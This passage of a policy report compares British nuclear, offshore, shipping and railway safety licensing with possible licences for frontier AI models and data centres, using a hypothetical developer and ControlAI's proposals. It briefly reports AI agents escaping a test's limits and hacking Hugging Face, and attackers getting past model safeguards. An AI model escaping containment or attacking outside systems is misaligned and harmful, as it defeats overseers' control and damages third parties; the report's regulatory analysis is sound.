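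The rules for hydrogen also show that an offshore safety case does not depend on a licence to exploit the seabed. Carbon storage, like petroleum, has its own licensing system, but the amended Regulations name no licensing authority for hydrogen. They define the hydrogen "licensee" as the person in control of the installation, and make that person the operator too.

Some carbon storage projects may not use a platform, because they can inject carbon dioxide through equipment on the seabed. HSE pointed out in 2025 that rules based on the presence of an installation would not cover these projects, and proposed extending the safety case duties to them. Four respondents objected that the safety case rules would not be relevant without an installation.

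HSE said it would proceed, but the amended 2015 Regulations still define carbon storage operations as activities "associated with an offshore installation". Regulation 17 forbids operating an installation without an accepted safety case. A project on the seabed would have to notify the regulator before drilling its wells, but it would apparently need a full safety case only if some of its equipment counted as an installation.

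## How does British safety law treat machines that move and designs that come from abroad?

British safety law covers machines that move as well as fixed plant such as power stations and production platforms. It applies to mobile drilling rigs, whichever country built them, and to nuclear-powered ships. Regulators examine foreign reactor designs before anyone has chosen a site, and on the railways they certify the company that runs the trains. But nearly all of these rules take effect only when something physical reaches Britain or its waters.

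### Drilling rigs

Oil companies hire mobile drilling rigs for one job after another. A rig might leave a shipyard in South Korea, drill off Norway for a year and then work for a different customer off Shetland.

Under regulation 18 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the owner of a rig must not move it in external waters to operate it there until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The owner must send the case at least three months before the move. The rule applies equally to Korean and Scottish rigs. It does not apply to a rig being towed past Aberdeen to Norway, because nobody intends to operate that rig in British waters.

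The regulator may know nothing about a rig until late in its life. The operator of a production platform must submit the design early enough to change it, but a rig's owner has no such duty. The owner only has to set up its verification scheme before the rig moves into external waters. British law therefore accepts that the rig may already be finished, and requires the owner to show that it is safe as it stands.

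Once the regulator has accepted a rig's safety case, the rig can move from well to well. The 2015 Regulations automatically treat a new location as a material change for a production platform, but not for a rig. A rig can also extract oil for up to 90 days to test a well without becoming a production installation. An owner who wants to convert a rig into a production installation must notify the regulator before finishing the design of the conversion. The regulator must then accept a revised safety case from the operator before production starts.

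The owner cannot know in advance every job that customers will want the rig to do, so regulation 16(1)(e) requires the safety case to show that the owner has identified the major hazards of every operation the rig can perform. If the rig can drill into very high-pressure reservoirs, the owner has to consider the hazards of doing so, even if its first British customer wants an easy well.

Both rules look useful for AI. A British regulator might first see an American model after its developer has finished training it, much as it first sees a Korean rig after the rig is built. Customers will use a general-purpose model for jobs its developer never planned, so the regulator would want to know what the model can do as well as what the developer markets it for.

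Engineers can work out most of what a rig can do from its equipment, such as how deep it can drill and how much it can lift, but AI developers often discover a model's abilities by testing it, and may miss some. Regulation 16(2) requires only the details that the owner could reasonably be expected to address when it sends the safety case. That limit probably lets a rig's owner leave out very little, but the same limit could let an AI developer leave out the most worrying hazards, because nobody has found them yet.

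A rig also arrives at the border as one object, at one time. Its owner knows when the rig will move and can therefore submit its safety case the required three months ahead. An AI model served from computers abroad never crosses the border in this way.

### Reactors in ships

By contrast, section 1 of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* excludes from site licensing any reactor "comprised in a means of transport, whether by land, water or air". A site licence would suit a ship badly because it applies to a mapped piece of land, which the ship would leave.

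Civil nuclear ships come under the *Merchant Shipping (Nuclear Ships) Regulations 2022* instead. These apply an international convention on safety at sea and the Nuclear Code, which the United Nations' International Maritime Organization adopted in 1981. Britain was about 40 years late in matching the Code, according to World Nuclear News' *UK introducing regulation for nuclear shipping*.

The rules cover UK nuclear ships anywhere in the world and foreign ones while they are in UK waters. They exclude warships and government ships on non-commercial service.

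Nobody may start building a UK nuclear ship until the Secretary of State has approved a safety assessment, which must cover hazards to the crew, passengers and public, at sea and in port. Construction counts as starting when the shipyard lays the keel or reaches a similar stage, which can be when it has assembled 50 tons of the ship or 1% of its structural material, whichever is less. The Secretary of State must also approve the reactor's design and the operating manual. Surveyors inspect the ship before it enters service and then every year, because its safety certificate lasts for 12 months at most.

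A foreign ship also needs a safety assessment, which the Secretary of State must have access to at least 12 months before the ship arrives in UK waters. But the 2022 Regulations do not require the Secretary of State to approve the assessment. The country where the ship is registered, known as its flag state, approves the operating manual, and the ship must carry a valid certificate.

British officers can check that certificate before the ship enters port and while it is there. They can compare the ship's condition with the certificate and look for unreasonable radiation hazards. If the ship does not comply, they can detain it, and Britain must then inform the flag state.

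Britain can leave much of the safety checking to flag states because most foreign ships will come from countries that have joined the same convention. A British rule for foreign AI models could copy the 12 months' notice, but it could rely on foreign certificates only if other countries agreed to issue them to a common standard. The shipping rules are largely untested, since shipyards have built only a handful of nuclear merchant ships.

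When one regime excludes something, it can be unclear whether another covers it. The 2022 Regulations define a nuclear ship by its propulsion, so they would not cover a barge that has to be towed and carries a reactor only to supply a town with electricity. Whether the barge needed a site licence would presumably depend on whether it counted as a means of transport.

### Reactor designs without a site

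British regulators can assess a reactor design years before anyone builds the reactor. In generic design assessment (GDA), ONR, the Environment Agency and Natural Resources Wales (NRW) examine a power station design without tying it to a particular site. The applicant is normally the company selling the reactor, and it can be foreign. The UK government's *Entry to Generic Design Assessment for Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2022) lists the documents that a company incorporated abroad must supply.

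Many of the reactor designs that British regulators assess are foreign. ONR's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) records that by 2017 the regulators had completed assessments of the French EPR, the American AP1000 and a boiling water reactor from Hitachi-GE. In September 2026 the government told them to begin assessing the Xe-100, an American gas-cooled reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026). The developers' preferred first site is Hartlepool, but the regulators will assess the design separately from any application to build it there.

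The assessment has three steps:

1. The regulators and the company agree what the assessment will cover, and the company identifies any obvious gaps in its case.
2. The regulators look for fundamental problems that could rule the design out in Britain.
3. They examine the safety, security and environmental evidence in detail, by sampling it.

A company can stop after the second of the design assessment's three steps. ONR's 2019 guidance allowed about four years for all three. The regulators now want to complete assessments within two years, not counting the first step, according to ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*.

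If a design passes the full assessment, ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation, which is valid for ten years. The Environment Agency issues a separate statement on the design's environmental aspects. Neither document allows anyone to build a reactor, and the results of GDA have no binding legal status. GDA is also voluntary, and some companies are now skipping it and applying directly for a site licence.

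A site licence is still necessary because a power station's safety also depends on where it is built and who runs it. ONR judges the design against a "generic site envelope", a set of assumptions about the places where someone might build it. A real site may have weaker ground or a greater risk of flooding. The company selling the reactor may have no part in running it, so ONR also has to examine the organisation that will. Some problems can't be settled until the operator makes its own choices or builds and tests the plant. ONR records these as "assessment findings" for the future licensee to resolve.

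The earlier work still saves time. ONR says it will not reassess the parts of the safety case it has already examined, unless later design changes affect them.

In the 2019 guidance, ONR declines to assess a distinctive safety system, such as a reactor's control technology, separately from the rest of the plant. One reason is that it cannot vouch for a component that companies may use in a range of applications. A regulator asked to approve an AI model could face a similar problem, because a model that behaves safely in one product may behave dangerously in another that gives it more access to other software.

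### Using a foreign regulator's work

When another country has examined a reactor design, British regulators can use its findings, but they cannot simply adopt its decision. ONR, the Environment Agency and NRW point out in their May 2026 policy, *Leveraging international regulators' assessments*, that international law requires Britain to keep an independent nuclear regulator. Anyone who builds a plant in Great Britain always needs a safety case for that site.

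British regulators consider how much of the foreign assessment they can read, how closely the foreign regulator's standards match their own, and how important the point at issue is. If the foreign regulator has blacked out most of its report, the British regulators will have to do most of the assessment themselves.

One example is the fuel for the SMR-300, a small reactor from the American company Holtec. Damaged fuel can be extremely dangerous, but these fuel assemblies were a standard product, already used in reactors around the world, and the US nuclear regulator had assessed them. ONR therefore only checked that Holtec's design would keep the fuel within its proven limits. It still made its own judgement, and left the detailed assessment for later.

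### Packages for radioactive material

ONR also approves designs for some containers that carry radioactive material. Countries base their rules on the same International Atomic Energy Agency regulations, and the more hazardous kinds of package need official approval before use. ONR's *Guidance for Applications for UK Competent Authority Approval* (2023) explains that applicants can support a design with physical tests, calculations, reasoned argument or a mixture of these. They can also ask ONR to validate an approval from another country.

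ONR does not always do so in full. ONR's *Renewal of package design approval for 30B UF6 Cylinders without Protective Overpacks* (2026) concerns steel cylinders containing residual uranium hexafluoride, a compound used in making nuclear fuel. Urenco UK wanted to transport them in Britain and already had an American certificate for the design.

That certificate placed no limit on how many cylinders could travel together. If too much of the uranium in them came together, it could start a chain reaction. ONR decided that the lack of a limit did not satisfy the transport rules in all conditions, so it issued its own British certificate with extra controls on how many cylinders a vehicle could carry. In 2026 its assessor recommended renewing the approval until July 2030, with a new certificate that does not refer to the American one.

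ONR can be more willing to accept a foreign approval. In its *Validation of package design approval certificates* (2025), for example, an assessor recommended validating three French certificates.

One approval can cover many packages built to the same design, but it doesn't show that each one is safe on the day it travels. For the uranium cylinders, ONR's assessor recommended a condition that the sender measure the radiation at the surface before transport. Exact copies of an AI model's weights vary less than steel cylinders do, so testing one copy should reveal a lot about the rest. That stops being true once a customer retrains a copy or puts it in a different product.

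### Train companies

Railway law attaches one of its main permissions to a company's operation. Under the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006, a company generally needs a safety certificate to run trains on Britain's main line network. The Office of Rail and Road, the railway regulator, issues the certificate if it is satisfied with the company's safety management system. This system consists of the responsibilities and procedures the company uses to control its risks, including how it trains drivers, maintains trains and learns from accidents.

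A train operator's safety certificate covers a type and scale of operation and lasts for up to five years. An operator that wants to change its operation substantially must apply for an amended certificate. New trains need their own authorisation before they enter service, and whoever manages the track needs a separate safety authorisation. Railway law therefore regulates the operator separately from the machine, as motoring law does.

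Before 2006, railway companies had to prepare safety cases. British safety cases have therefore not always covered fixed installations, and one could presumably cover the way an AI developer runs its business.

Foreign approval has counted on the railways too. While Britain was in the European Union, a train company's safety certificate had two parts. The first covered the company's general management system, and other member states recognised it. The second covered the particular national network. A French train company could therefore use the first part in Britain, but still had to satisfy the British regulator about running trains there. Britain stopped recognising first parts issued in other member states after it left the EU.

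### What has to reach Britain

These schemes can apply to a machine, a design or a company's operation, but most cannot compel anyone to do anything unless there is something physical in Britain.

| Scheme | What the regulator examines | What brings the rule into effect |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling rig | The owner's safety case for the rig | The owner moves the rig in external waters to operate it there |
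| Foreign nuclear ship | The ship, its certificate and its safety assessment | The ship comes to UK waters, with access to the assessment 12 months earlier |
| UK nuclear ship | The design, safety assessment and finished ship | Someone plans to build or operate a UK ship, wherever it is |
| Reactor design | The design and the evidence for it | A company asks for an assessment |
| Transport package | The design and the evidence for it | Someone wants to transport the package in Britain |
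| Train company | How the company manages safety | The company wants to run trains on British track |

British regulators often assess an object before it reaches Britain. ONR can approve a package before any example of it has left America, and the government can read a foreign ship's safety assessment a year before the ship arrives. But an American company that never sends the package or the ship to Britain can ignore both sets of rules.

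Design assessment needs only documents, so it is the easiest of these techniques to use on something that stays abroad. It is also voluntary, and reactor companies pay for it because they hope someone will build their design in Britain, where a site licence is compulsory. An AI developer that could serve British customers without needing permission would have less reason to cooperate.

The rules for UK nuclear ships are the exception, because they are compulsory and apply wherever the ship goes. They can apply abroad because the ship has a legal connection with Britain, usually through registration. An AI model does not acquire a nationality by registration as a ship does, so Parliament would have to decide what connection with Britain was enough for British rules to apply.

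## Where do the nuclear and offshore rules fail when applied to an AI model?

A British regulator can control a reactor or an oil platform because the installation stays in one place, one company runs it, and most of the danger stops when that company shuts it down. A frontier AI model has some of these features for part of its life.

Suppose an American company, Bluestem, trains a model called Sorrel in a rented data centre in Texas. It copies the weights to clusters of chips in Virginia and Ireland, and people in Britain use Sorrel over the internet. A British bank, Tarn, adapts the model to answer customers' questions. A year later, Bluestem publishes the weights of a newer version, Sorrel 2, for anyone to download.

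### Seven things the rules rely on

| What the rules rely on | Reactor | Oil platform | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place within British jurisdiction | A mapped site | A position in external waters | Usually abroad, often in several places |
| An object with a boundary | The site and its listed installations | The structure | The weights are an exact file, but the product includes other software |
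| One company in control | The licensee | The operator or owner | The developer, until it hands over or publishes the weights |
| A hazard that arises there | Radiation from material on the site | Fires, leaks and structural failures | Harm mostly occurs elsewhere, through what the model writes or does |
| A datable event to put permission before | First important concrete, first fuel | First drilling or first petroleum aboard | Several dates, none clearly the start of the danger |
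| Changes the regulator can notice | Building work and deliveries | Building work, or a move | New weights, with no outward sign |
| A shutdown order that ends the hazard | Mostly, though the fuel needs cooling | Mostly, though the wells must stay sealed | Only while the company that receives the order controls every copy |

Most frontier training takes place outside Britain. Of the 99 large AI data centres that the research group Epoch AI covers, 15 are in Texas, and the five with the most computing power are all in the United States. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, which uses a database of notable models, estimates that the US and China account for nearly all the computation used to train frontier models. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describe most of the leading developers as American or Chinese and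 "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". That is too strong if it refers to the companies' nationality, since a Texan company that runs a platform off Aberdeen has to obey British law, but it is a fairer description of the computers used for training.

Sorrel's weights have a clearer boundary than any reactor, because two copies either match exactly or they don't. The boundary around the machines that produce the weights is harder to draw. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is to count buildings less than 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not they are networked together. A single training run can also use several data centres. Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", according to the head of its cloud business in DCD's *Training Gemini*. Meta's next step is a single training network that spans more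 than one region, according to *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, in the newsletter measuredai. ONR can treat two nuclear installations as one site when a public road runs between them, but it would be hard to justify doing the same for buildings in Texas and Ohio.

Bluestem rents its data centre, as many real developers do. Amazon owns the New Carlisle data centre that Anthropic uses, and Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2 in Memphis, which SpaceXAI owns. The owner of such a building can cut the power, but the developer decides what the chips compute. This difficulty looks manageable, because offshore law makes the company that runs a rig responsible for it even if a bank owns it, and an AI law could make the developer responsible in the same way.

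A model's hazards are harder to fit into rules about places. A data centre can catch fire, but that isn't the reason for proposing a frontier AI licence. Sorrel could help a fraudster in Leeds write convincing letters while the data centre in Ireland ran normally. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where other people store models and data, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter to the AI minister. An inspector at the data centre that day would probably have noticed nothing. Radiation can also travel beyond a nuclear site, but it comes from material that the licensee can locate and count.

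The Hugging Face incident also shows why it is hard to decide when Bluestem should need permission. Bluestem can give exact dates for the start of training, the first use by its own staff and the public launch. But there is no finished model to test when training starts, and by the launch Sorrel may already have done harm during testing. A regulator could require permission at several points, as ONR does with its hold points for a reactor.

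After launch, Bluestem can replace Sorrel's weights overnight without altering the building. Users might notice different answers, but they could not tell whether Bluestem had changed the weights, the filters or the instructions it gives the model. Nuclear and offshore regulators also depend on companies to report changes, but they have a better chance than an AI regulator of catching an unreported one, because a new cooling system needs contractors, cranes and deliveries.

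After a reactor shuts down, its used fuel remains dangerous for years because it gives off heat and radiation, but it stays in a known place where the licensee can manage it. To shut down Sorrel, Bluestem would have to turn off the copies in Virginia and Ireland and stop anyone from starting the one in Texas. Once strangers had downloaded Sorrel 2, no order to Bluestem could shut it down.

### Applying the two rules to Sorrel

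Neither the nuclear rule nor the offshore rule covers Sorrel, because a model is neither a reactor nor an offshore installation. Suppose Parliament copied both rules with as few changes as possible. Under the copy of section 1 of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, nobody could "use a site for the purpose of installing or operating" a frontier model without a licence for that site. Under the copy of regulation 17 of the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, with "Britain" in place of "external waters", the operator would have to ensure that the model did not operate in Britain until a regulator had accepted its safety case.

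**Training in Texas.** Parliament can make laws about conduct abroad, but British courts presume that it has not done so unless the legislation makes this clear. Section 1 does not mention foreign sites, so it probably would not apply to the site Bluestem uses in Texas, even if training Sorrel there counted as installing it, much as building a reactor does. Regulation 17 would not cover the training even in Britain if "operating" started at a point equivalent to the first petroleum coming aboard. Bluestem could then finish training Sorrel before the regulator accepted the safety case, just as an offshore company can finish building its platform.

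Bluestem would therefore not need the regulator's permission. The regulator could ask for documents or a chance to test the model, but Bluestem could decline. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, is already in this position. It relies on voluntary cooperation, which, as the Commons committee points out, does not guarantee access to a model before release.

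When the file is copied to the clusters in Virginia and Ireland, a rule modelled on section 1 would not require a licence for either, because neither is in Britain. If both were in Britain, each site would need its own licence, even though they held the same file.

The offshore rule that a relocated production platform needs a revised safety case would not help much either. Moving a platform removes it from its old site, but when Bluestem sends Sorrel to Ireland, the Texas copy stays where it was. The regulator could not inspect or stop any of the three copies, and might not know how many there were.

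Suppose a woman in Leeds types a question to Sorrel, and a computer in Ireland sends the answer. A rule copied from section 1 of the nuclear Act would not apply, because nobody has installed Sorrel in her house or is running it there. The argument for applying a copy of offshore regulation 17 is slightly better, because that regulation does not use the word "site" and Bluestem might be said to operate Sorrel in Britain, where the answers arrive.

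Nuclear and offshore rules apply where the plant operates, wherever its customers are. British homes use electricity from French reactors and gas from Norwegian platforms, but ONR does not license those reactors, and Britain's offshore regulator does not accept those platforms' safety cases. This is sensible for electricity, which is no more dangerous to use when it comes from a reactor. It is much less sensible for Sorrel, because the danger may come from its answers rather than from the site where it runs.

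An inspector who visited the woman in Leeds would find only a web browser. To stop Sorrel from answering her, the regulator would need a rule about supplying the service, which neither the nuclear nor the offshore rules provide.

**Adapting the model for a bank.** Tarn could send Bluestem examples of good answers, and Bluestem could fine-tune a copy of the model on them and run it in Ireland. The bank's staff and customers would use the adapted model from Britain, but neither rule would apply, for the same reasons as before.

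Alternatively, Bluestem could give Tarn the weights to install in the bank's own data centre in Slough. Both rules would then apply, because a British company would be operating a model at a site in Britain. The regulator could refuse permission, inspect the computers, require its consent for further changes and order the bank to switch the model off.

The regulator would still be dealing with the company that knows less about Sorrel. Tarn could explain its own changes and how its staff supervise the answers, but it may not know what data Bluestem used or which dangerous abilities Bluestem found in testing. The operator of a foreign-designed reactor has a similar problem, and ONR expects it to obtain and understand the designer's evidence. A medium-sized bank buying a chatbot may not be able to insist on getting that evidence, as a company spending billions on a reactor can. If the regulator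 shut down the computers in Slough, the original Sorrel would also keep running in Ireland.

**Publishing the newer version.** Bluestem publishes Sorrel 2, and a student in Cardiff runs it on a powerful computer in her flat. Under the rule copied from section 1, she needs a licence because she is using a site to operate a frontier model. She cannot get one, because only a body corporate can hold a nuclear site licence. She could face up to two years in prison, as could thousands of others who run the model. Bluestem would not break the rule, because publishing a model is neither installing nor operating one on a British site.

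Regulation 17 would require the student to submit a safety case six months before she started. Operators can share a safety case only if they agree on it, which thousands of strangers are unlikely to do.

The regulator could in theory inspect the flats and offices where people were running Sorrel 2, but it would find only a few of them, and stopping one copy would not affect the others.

### Distance, copying and open-ended use

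The two rules do not cover Sorrel, for three separate reasons: the computers are abroad, anyone who holds the weights can copy them, and nobody has decided in advance what the model will be used for. Moving the training to Britain would solve only part of the problem.

A French reactor is also abroad, and that alone puts it outside ONR's control. But unlike an AI model, it produces electricity and can't be copied overnight. Location also mattered in a British copyright case, even though the developer was based in London. Getty Images sued Stability AI over using its pictures to train an image generator. According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*, Getty dropped its claims about the training at the end of the trial because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK.

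Getty also argued that Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK by supplying the model there. The High Court rejected this because the model had never stored or copied any of the pictures, as A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* explains. The claim failed because of what the weights contained, not because of distance. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

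Britain could try to attract more training. The industry body techUK has warned that without copyright reform, the country risks becoming mainly a market for models trained elsewhere. techUK has a reason to stress this risk because it wants the law changed, but Britain already seems fairly close to being such a market.

If every developer trained in Britain, and Bluestem trained Sorrel in Slough, the copy of section 1 would work quite well at first. The regulator could require permission before the run started, visit the building, ask for test results and order a halt. Bluestem could tell the regulator exactly where the weights were.

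The copying problem would remain. Bluestem might also send the weights to Virginia to serve its American customers, which would add the problem of distance. Parliament could forbid such exports and punish Bluestem for breaking the rule, but it could not recover weights that a thief had copied or that Bluestem had already published.

Open-ended use would also remain a problem even if there were only one copy of Sorrel and nobody could move it. In a single week, Sorrel might draft letters for Tarn, explain chemistry to a student and look for flaws in a company's software. The Commons committee says this range of purposes distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools. In a reactor's safety case, the company can set a maximum coolant temperature and explain what happens below it. Bluestem could forbid some uses of Sorrel, but it could not list all the others. Some uses are also hard to judge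 from the request alone, since finding a software flaw helps both an engineer who wants to repair it and a criminal who wants to exploit it.

People find most new uses for a model after its training has finished. A British regulator with full access to the training site could therefore approve Sorrel on good evidence and still be wrong about how people would use it. The regulator would need a way to revisit its decision, just as the offshore regulator can order a company to review or revise its safety case.

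### Parts of the rules that could still work

The nuclear and offshore rules partly fit AI. Bluestem needs one or more enormous data centres to train Sorrel, although it can copy the trained model in hours.

Outsiders can find these data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains how researchers estimate their power capacity by measuring chillers and cooling towers in satellite images, then check the result against permits and company statements. The largest sites they track take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of capacity, so a regulator with authority over the land would have plenty of warning. It would still have to ask what the chips were doing, because a developer can use the same data centre for experiments, training and serving, and these may look alike from above.

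While Bluestem keeps Sorrel's weights private, there is also one company to give orders to. Bluestem decides whether the copies run, even if they are in Texas, Virginia and Ireland. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* says US export controls temporarily forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. A government with authority over the developer can evidently interrupt a closed model's service quickly. Here that government was American, and the researchers were worried about Britain losing access.

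Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent misuse. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that, in tests, sophisticated attackers could get past models' safeguards around half the time with ten attempts. But Bluestem could respond by closing an attacker's account, improving a filter or withdrawing Sorrel.

Some frontier research also takes place in Britain. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, is American-owned but based in London. Roxanne Carter, a Google policy official, told the House of Lords in January 2026 that DeepMind "was founded in the UK with cutting-edge research and development" (transcript in Communications and Digital Committee, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

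It is less clear where Google DeepMind trains its models. Google would not tell DCD how many locations it had used for Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)*, *Google Omaha* and *Google New Albany* describe large Google data centres in Iowa, Nebraska and Ohio, and list Google DeepMind as a user of each, but only as speculation. Carter told the Lords that Google was investing £5 billion in Britain over two years, including £1 billion for a new data centre, but did not say whether Google would train frontier models there. None of this shows whether Google trains its largest models in Britain.

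Google DeepMind has promised AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" in an agreement with the government's science department (DSIT), the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*. British officials can therefore learn about some frontier models without authority over the buildings where they were trained. If Parliament wanted to make that access compulsory, Google DeepMind would be easier to start with than Bluestem because it has offices and staff in London. But a licence for those offices might cover the people who design a training run without covering any of the chips it runs on.

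## Could a licence attach to data centres?

A data centre stays in one place, which makes it the nearest thing in AI to a licensed nuclear site. Parliament could require anyone running a large data centre in Britain to hold a licence from a regulator, and inspectors could visit to check compliance. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, has proposed this kind of licence and two others.

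### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes making Britain's AISI an independent regulator with power to issue licences and enforce safety standards.

The compute licence most resembles a nuclear site licence. Cloud companies and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP/s (100 million billion operations per second) would need one. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are, much as banks do when people open accounts.

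A developer would need a training licence to train a model using a total of more than 10^25 FLOP. It would have to present risk-control plans that match the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, including procedures for shutting down a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Companies that build on a licensed model would need an application licence. Approval would be automatic unless the new application made the model significantly more capable.

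Suppose a company called Keld owns a data centre in Slough and rents it to Bluestem, the American developer of Sorrel. Keld would need the compute licence. Bluestem would need a training licence if it trained Sorrel's successor there with more than 10^25 FLOP. Tarn, the bank that adapts Sorrel for its customers, would need an application licence, which it would probably get automatically. The brief does not say whether Bluestem would need a training licence if it trained the model in Texas and only served it from Slough.

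A new AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of models or applications. ControlAI would also ban some systems even below the thresholds, including AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI for which nobody can make a robust safety case about its dangerous capabilities, and AI that improves or develops other AI. The last ban would affect the automated research that developers already do. Keld could not easily help to enforce it, because a landlord cannot tell from outside the machines what a model is doing.

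### What the compute threshold would catch

Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. A data centre would reach ControlAI's threshold with about 100 H100s, or with about 40 of Nvidia's later Blackwell chips. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in cabinets of 72, so one cabinet would be enough.

Dividing the computation a training run needs (in FLOP) by a data centre's speed (in FLOP/s) gives the time the run would take. At full use, a data centre at 10^17 FLOP/s would need 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years, to perform 10^25 FLOP. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so the last column of the table assumes that they achieve 40% of their maximum speed.

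| Maximum speed | Blackwell chips, roughly | Time to 10^25 FLOP at full use | Time at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 40 | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 400 | 116 days | 290 days |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 4,000 | 12 days | 29 days |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 40,000 | 28 hours | 3 days |

A data centre just above the threshold for a compute licence would be far too slow for training a model that needed a training licence. The low threshold would still make it harder to train such a model at unlicensed sites. A developer that wanted to perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, with chips running at 40% of their maximum speed, would need a total capacity of about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or roughly 1,300 Blackwell chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set its reporting threshold for computing clusters at 10^20 FLOP/s. A British licence with that threshold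 would not cover this developer. To avoid needing a licence under ControlAI's threshold, the developer would have to spread the run over more than 30 sites, and the connections between them would slow it down.

The disadvantage is that the licence would cover many places that are not trying to build frontier models. A bank or a hospital research group with one cabinet of chips would need a licence. The University of Bristol would too, because its Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation and runs at about 50 times the threshold. ControlAI's brief contains no exemption for universities or small users. The regulator could perhaps give them a short list of conditions and inspect only sites that could finish a large training run in weeks.

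Parliament would also need to define the threshold more precisely. The same chips perform about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a data centre could be above or below 10^17 FLOP/s depending on which precision is counted. Some data centre companies rent out space for their customers' machines. They know how much electricity each customer uses, but they may not know how many operations per second the customer's chips can perform.

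### What Britain hosts

*Data centres* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, puts Britain's data centre capacity at about two gigawatts, measured as the maximum electrical power the centres can draw. The largest sites that Epoch AI tracks reach one gigawatt each, so two of them could match all of Britain's data centres. Much of the British capacity is used for ordinary work such as storing company records. BBC News reported an estimate of 477 British data centres in 2025, but the count is a poor guide to AI because one large site can have more capacity than dozens of small ones.

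The government estimates that Britain will need around six gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030. It has designated five AI Growth Zones, which can support data centres of more than 500 megawatts. Operators there will get faster grid connections and lower energy bills.

A 500-megawatt site full of Blackwell chips could run at roughly 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, after allowing for cooling. At 40% of that speed, it would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 14 hours. If companies fill the zones with AI chips, Britain will have several sites where a developer could train a very large model, and a licence for data centres would be more useful than it would be now.

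A developer still would not have to use British data centres. There are good reasons to do some computing in Britain. A government department may insist that secret files stay in the country, and a trading firm may want its computers close to its markets. There are fewer reasons to train a model there, because nobody is waiting for an answer and the developer can send the finished weights anywhere. Clark and colleagues cite a finding by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States. Connecting a data centre to the British grid can also take years. A strict licence would add to these disadvantages, and the developers it was meant to cover would be the ones who could leave most easily.

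The government can, however, offer data centres help with electricity in return for safety commitments. In October 2026 it published a Data Centre Covenant, a voluntary set of tests that cover, for example, environmental standards and investment in local skills. "Strategic" data centres that pass get help with a quicker grid connection, and "exceptionally strategic" ones may generate their own power while they wait. Clark and colleagues give no example of a test that concerns the safety of the AI inside, but the government could add one, such as a promise to tell AISI about large training runs. The test would bind only companies that wanted the benefits, but a company facing years without electricity may want them badly.

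A new data centre also needs planning permission, which attaches to the land. Planning authorities consider matters such as noise, traffic and the building's appearance. In England, the government now requires local authorities to give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, which favours approval.

### Duties to keep the computers secure

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill places new duties on British data centres. It extends 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as energy and water companies, to protect the computer systems they depend on. The Commons sent the Bill to the Lords in June 2026, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). Pinsent Masons noted that plans to implement it run into 2029.

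Whether the Bill covers a data centre depends on its "rated IT load", the power available for computing equipment. As introduced, it covered centres of one megawatt or more, or ten megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself. Kanishka Narayan, then a minister in the science department, told MPs that capacity was a proxy for how essential a site was, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). He added that the Bill could partly cover a smaller centre as a critical supplier if essential services relied on it. The House of Lords' *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment from Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, that would let Ofcom, the communications regulator, bring in small but important centres directly.

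These thresholds cover different buildings from ControlAI's. One cabinet of Blackwell chips draws little more than a tenth of a megawatt, so a small AI site could need ControlAI's licence while falling far below the Bill's thresholds. A large data centre full of ordinary servers for email and websites could meet the Bill's thresholds without needing ControlAI's licence.

An operator covered by the Bill must take appropriate measures against threats to its systems. It must also report "data centre incidents", including ones that could have had a significant impact but did not, much as the offshore rules count a near miss as a major accident. It does not need permission to open, nor does it need a regulator to accept a safety case.

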